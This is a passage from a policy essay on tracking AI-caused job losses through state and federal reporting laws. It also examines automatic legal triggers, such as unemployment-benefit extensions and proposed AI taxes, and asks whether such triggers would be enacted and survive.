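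The ozone shown in the image had been thinning for years, but the public learned of it all at once. The British team had measured ozone at the station since the 1950s, so its scientists could tell how unusual the readings of the early 1980s were. A long record of graduate hiring might surprise the public in the same way.

But CFCs were easier to regulate than AI. A few companies made most of them, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. A limit on replacing workers with AI would require thousands of employers to each give up a saving. Smoking and ozone are also well-known examples partly because governments eventually acted. Countries signed a convention on climate change in 1992, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

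### Counting the jobs that AI replaces

Death certificates publicly documented the rise in lung cancer before anyone could explain it. There is no comparable record of why jobs disappear, but several American states are trying to create one.

In 2025, New York changed its form for reporting mass layoffs to ask employers whether AI was involved. A year later, no notice had cited it, Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Over the first eleven months of 2026, the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts across the country that employers had attributed to AI. The two figures cover different areas, but employers may also have more reason to mention AI in an announcement, where it may impress investors, than on a government form, where it may attract regulators. One employment lawyer told Giella that the checkbox would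 be only a formality without clear guidance.

Even the larger figure, which is 21% of all announced cuts in 2026, is open to argument. The figure for 2025 was 54,694 out of more than 1.1 million, or about 5%, according to Valerie Foushee's office (2026). The number rose about 2.6 times, but the share roughly quadrupled because total cuts fell. People could quote the share to alarm the public or the fall in total cuts to calm it.

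Connecticut began asking a similar question in October 2026. In September, California's governor signed a law that requires employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and the state to publish a summary every quarter. The law takes effect in July 2027.

These laws rely on layoff notices, so they would miss the insurance clerk's job, which her manager never refilled. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026 would cover such jobs. Firms with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded firms, would report each year how many workers they had displaced or hired because of AI. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026), they would also report how many previously filled positions they had chosen not to refill. The state would publish the totals by sector, region and firm size.

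That would produce an annual figure for the least visible kind of displacement. But firms would have to estimate it themselves, and a manager could always say she left a post empty because sales were slow. A firm that failed to report could pay up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which a large insurer could easily afford. The bill's sponsor had earlier wanted to tax firms that replaced workers with AI, but she told National Law Review (*New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026) that she dropped the tax because she had no good answer about where the money would go. In late August she was still urging the governor to sign the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

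In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job losses every quarter. Maruccia suggested in *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal* that support from both parties might help the bill pass, but it had stalled by October 2026. Warner and the Republican Ted Budd also proposed a voluntary version, which would let companies decline to share their data without penalty. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support that version, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*.

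California has tried to avoid relying on employers' judgement with a public tracker based on unemployment insurance claims. But only about one in four unemployed Americans receives these benefits, as Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work* points out, and claims can stay flat while unemployment rises. Graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim them.

Speakers at a Hoover Institution (2026) event worried that official statistics would arrive too late to guide policy. In a slow transition, starting to collect those statistics early matters much more than avoiding a year's delay.

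### Laws that act when a number crosses a line

Someone still has to decide to respond to a statistic, but a law can start the response automatically when an indicator reaches a set level. Such a trigger can also give a gradual change a specific date, much as the frozen-lake record did for warming winters.

American unemployment insurance has had such a trigger since 1970. The Extended Benefits programme adds weeks of payments in states where unemployment is high. Under one version of the rule, which is optional for states, the unemployment rate must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than at the same time in one of the previous two years. If the earlier rate was 6%, for example, the current rate must be at least 6.6%.

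The second condition directs the money to recessions, but it also writes a shifting baseline into law. Suppose unemployment starts at 4% and AI displaces 10% of workers at a steady rate. If all of them keep looking for work and find none, unemployment ends at 14%.

| Rule for paying extra weeks | Twenty-year transition | Forty-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| **Unemployment is at least 6.5%** | Starts in year 5 and continues | Starts in year 10 and continues |
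| **At least 6.5%, and 10% higher than one or two years earlier** | Starts in year 5, stops after year 14 | Never starts |

In the twenty-year case, unemployment rises by one percentage point every two years. That increase is large enough to pass the test if the rate was 6% two years earlier, but not if it was 11%, so the payments stop while unemployment is still climbing. In the forty-year case, unemployment rises by only half a point every two years. By the time it reaches 6.5%, it is about 8% higher than it was two years before, which is too small an increase to pass. The test then gets harder to pass as unemployment climbs, because half a point is a smaller share of a higher rate.

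A rule that extends unemployment benefits only when unemployment has risen can end the extension while unemployment is still high. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high without rising further, so Congress let states compare their current rate with rates from the past three years instead of two. California still lost its extra weeks of benefits in 2012, when more than 10% of its workforce was unemployed.

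A fixed threshold solves this problem, but its usefulness still depends on whom the indicator leaves out. If half of the displaced workers gave up looking for jobs, unemployment would rise about half as fast, and the twenty-year transition would produce roughly the same results as the forty-year one in the table. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs would account for people who had given up, though it would also respond to an ageing population.

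Members of Congress proposed several triggers in 2026. Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced a tax on major AI companies that would rise automatically with unemployment and pay for jobs in areas such as house-building and child care, Fortune (2026) reports. iProUP's *EE.UU. prepara un impuesto a la IA* (2026) gives the starting rate, for unemployment of 5% or less, as 2% of the value of tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or 3% of revenue. In both transitions in the table, unemployment would pass 5% after a tenth of the displacement.

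iProUP asks how anyone would determine how much unemployment AI had caused. A trigger based on total unemployment avoids the question, but at a price. American unemployment was above 5% from 2008 to 2015, long before AI could have been responsible, and a tax like Casar's would have risen then too.

In October, Senator Ron Wyden proposed doubling unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). AI companies have made similar suggestions. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes raising benefits and wage insurance automatically once measures of displacement reach a certain level. Hall suggests in his Free Systems essay that AI companies could commit now to share their profits if measured unemployment rises enough. None of these triggers was law by early December.

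A weaker trigger starts a review instead of a payment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments reconsider their plans once, for example, AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Officials would find this easier to accept than an automatic tax, mostly because a review wouldn't require them to act.

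### Would a trigger survive?

Legislatures can repeal the triggers they pass. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors if spending grew too fast. Doctors objected, and Congress repeatedly postponed the cuts from 2003 before abolishing the formula in 2015. But Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and pensioners would punish any party that stopped this. Triggers probably last when they pay a large group of voters and fail when they take money from a well-organised one. If so, Wyden's extra weeks would be safer from repeal than Casar's rising tax.

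Officials can also block a trigger, as the government of Bengal did in 1943 by not declaring a famine. Unemployment figures are harder to suppress because they come out every month, but they are still subject to political pressure. In August 2025, after a weak jobs report, President Trump dismissed the head of the agency that publishes the figures.

The more basic difficulty is that politicians have to pass the trigger before the crisis, and if they won't act without one, they may not pass it either. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, relaying a *New York Times* report on the Wyden bill, notes that Washington usually moves slowly unless there is an emergency, and that Republicans have mostly followed Trump's hands-off approach to AI. Similarly, India wrote its famine procedures in the 1880s, after a famine had killed millions.

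People who disagree about the future can agree on a trigger more easily than on a tax that starts today. A senator who thinks AI will create plenty of jobs should expect the extra benefits to cost nothing, because the trigger would never be met. Companies that would have to pay if the senator turned out to be wrong are harder to persuade.

### Writing the policy before the event

Advocates can have a bill ready before any trigger, so that a modest event is enough to pass it. The US drug laws and the Montreal Protocol both benefited from earlier preparation. Xavier Oberson, a tax scholar at the University of Geneva, wants governments to study a tax on AI now because an international agreement could take years. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, he says it would be "fine" if the tax turned out to be unnecessary.

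Unemployment insurance is a discouraging example, however, because even a worked-out proposal and one of the largest job losses in American history did not lead to permanent reform. KTVZ's *Wyden, colleagues introduce bill to overhaul unemployment insurance* (2023) quotes a supporter of an earlier Wyden bill as saying that official commissions recommended reforms in 1980 and 1996. When the pandemic came, Congress passed temporary payments instead. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Ranking Member Wyden Introduce Bold, New Legislation* describes Senate leaders' proposal to keep the expanded benefits until each state's economy had recovered, but Congress kept relying on expiry dates. Wyden introduced his permanent reform again in 2023 and 2025.

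Even a huge shock led to only temporary help, which is a problem for both the pessimists and the people drafting bills. The drafts may still have helped Congress act quickly, but nobody can know what it would have passed without them.

Hall doubts that voters would accept a new social contract designed by AI companies, since in his view people usually win such agreements through political conflict. He still wants researchers to draft and test policies years ahead, because politicians in a crisis will use whatever ideas are most readily available. He thinks that in 2026 those would be bans on data centres and on using AI in particular industries.

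A policy prepared in advance can also be designed for the wrong event. Hall reports that Anthropic has suggested an assistance programme for workers displaced by automation, modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which did almost nothing for people who lost their jobs to Chinese imports. Longer unemployment benefits would help a clerk who was dismissed by an insurer, but not a graduate the insurer decided not to hire. The 2023 version of Wyden's reform was better suited to gradual displacement because it included $250 a week for people outside the normal system, such as first-time jobseekers.

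These policies would do little for people who kept a comfortable income while losing their influence over the economy and the state. Casar's tax depends on unemployment, which might stay low if people lived on investments or government payments and stopped looking for work. A policy triggered by lost influence would need an agreed measure of influence and a legislature that still answered to the people losing it.
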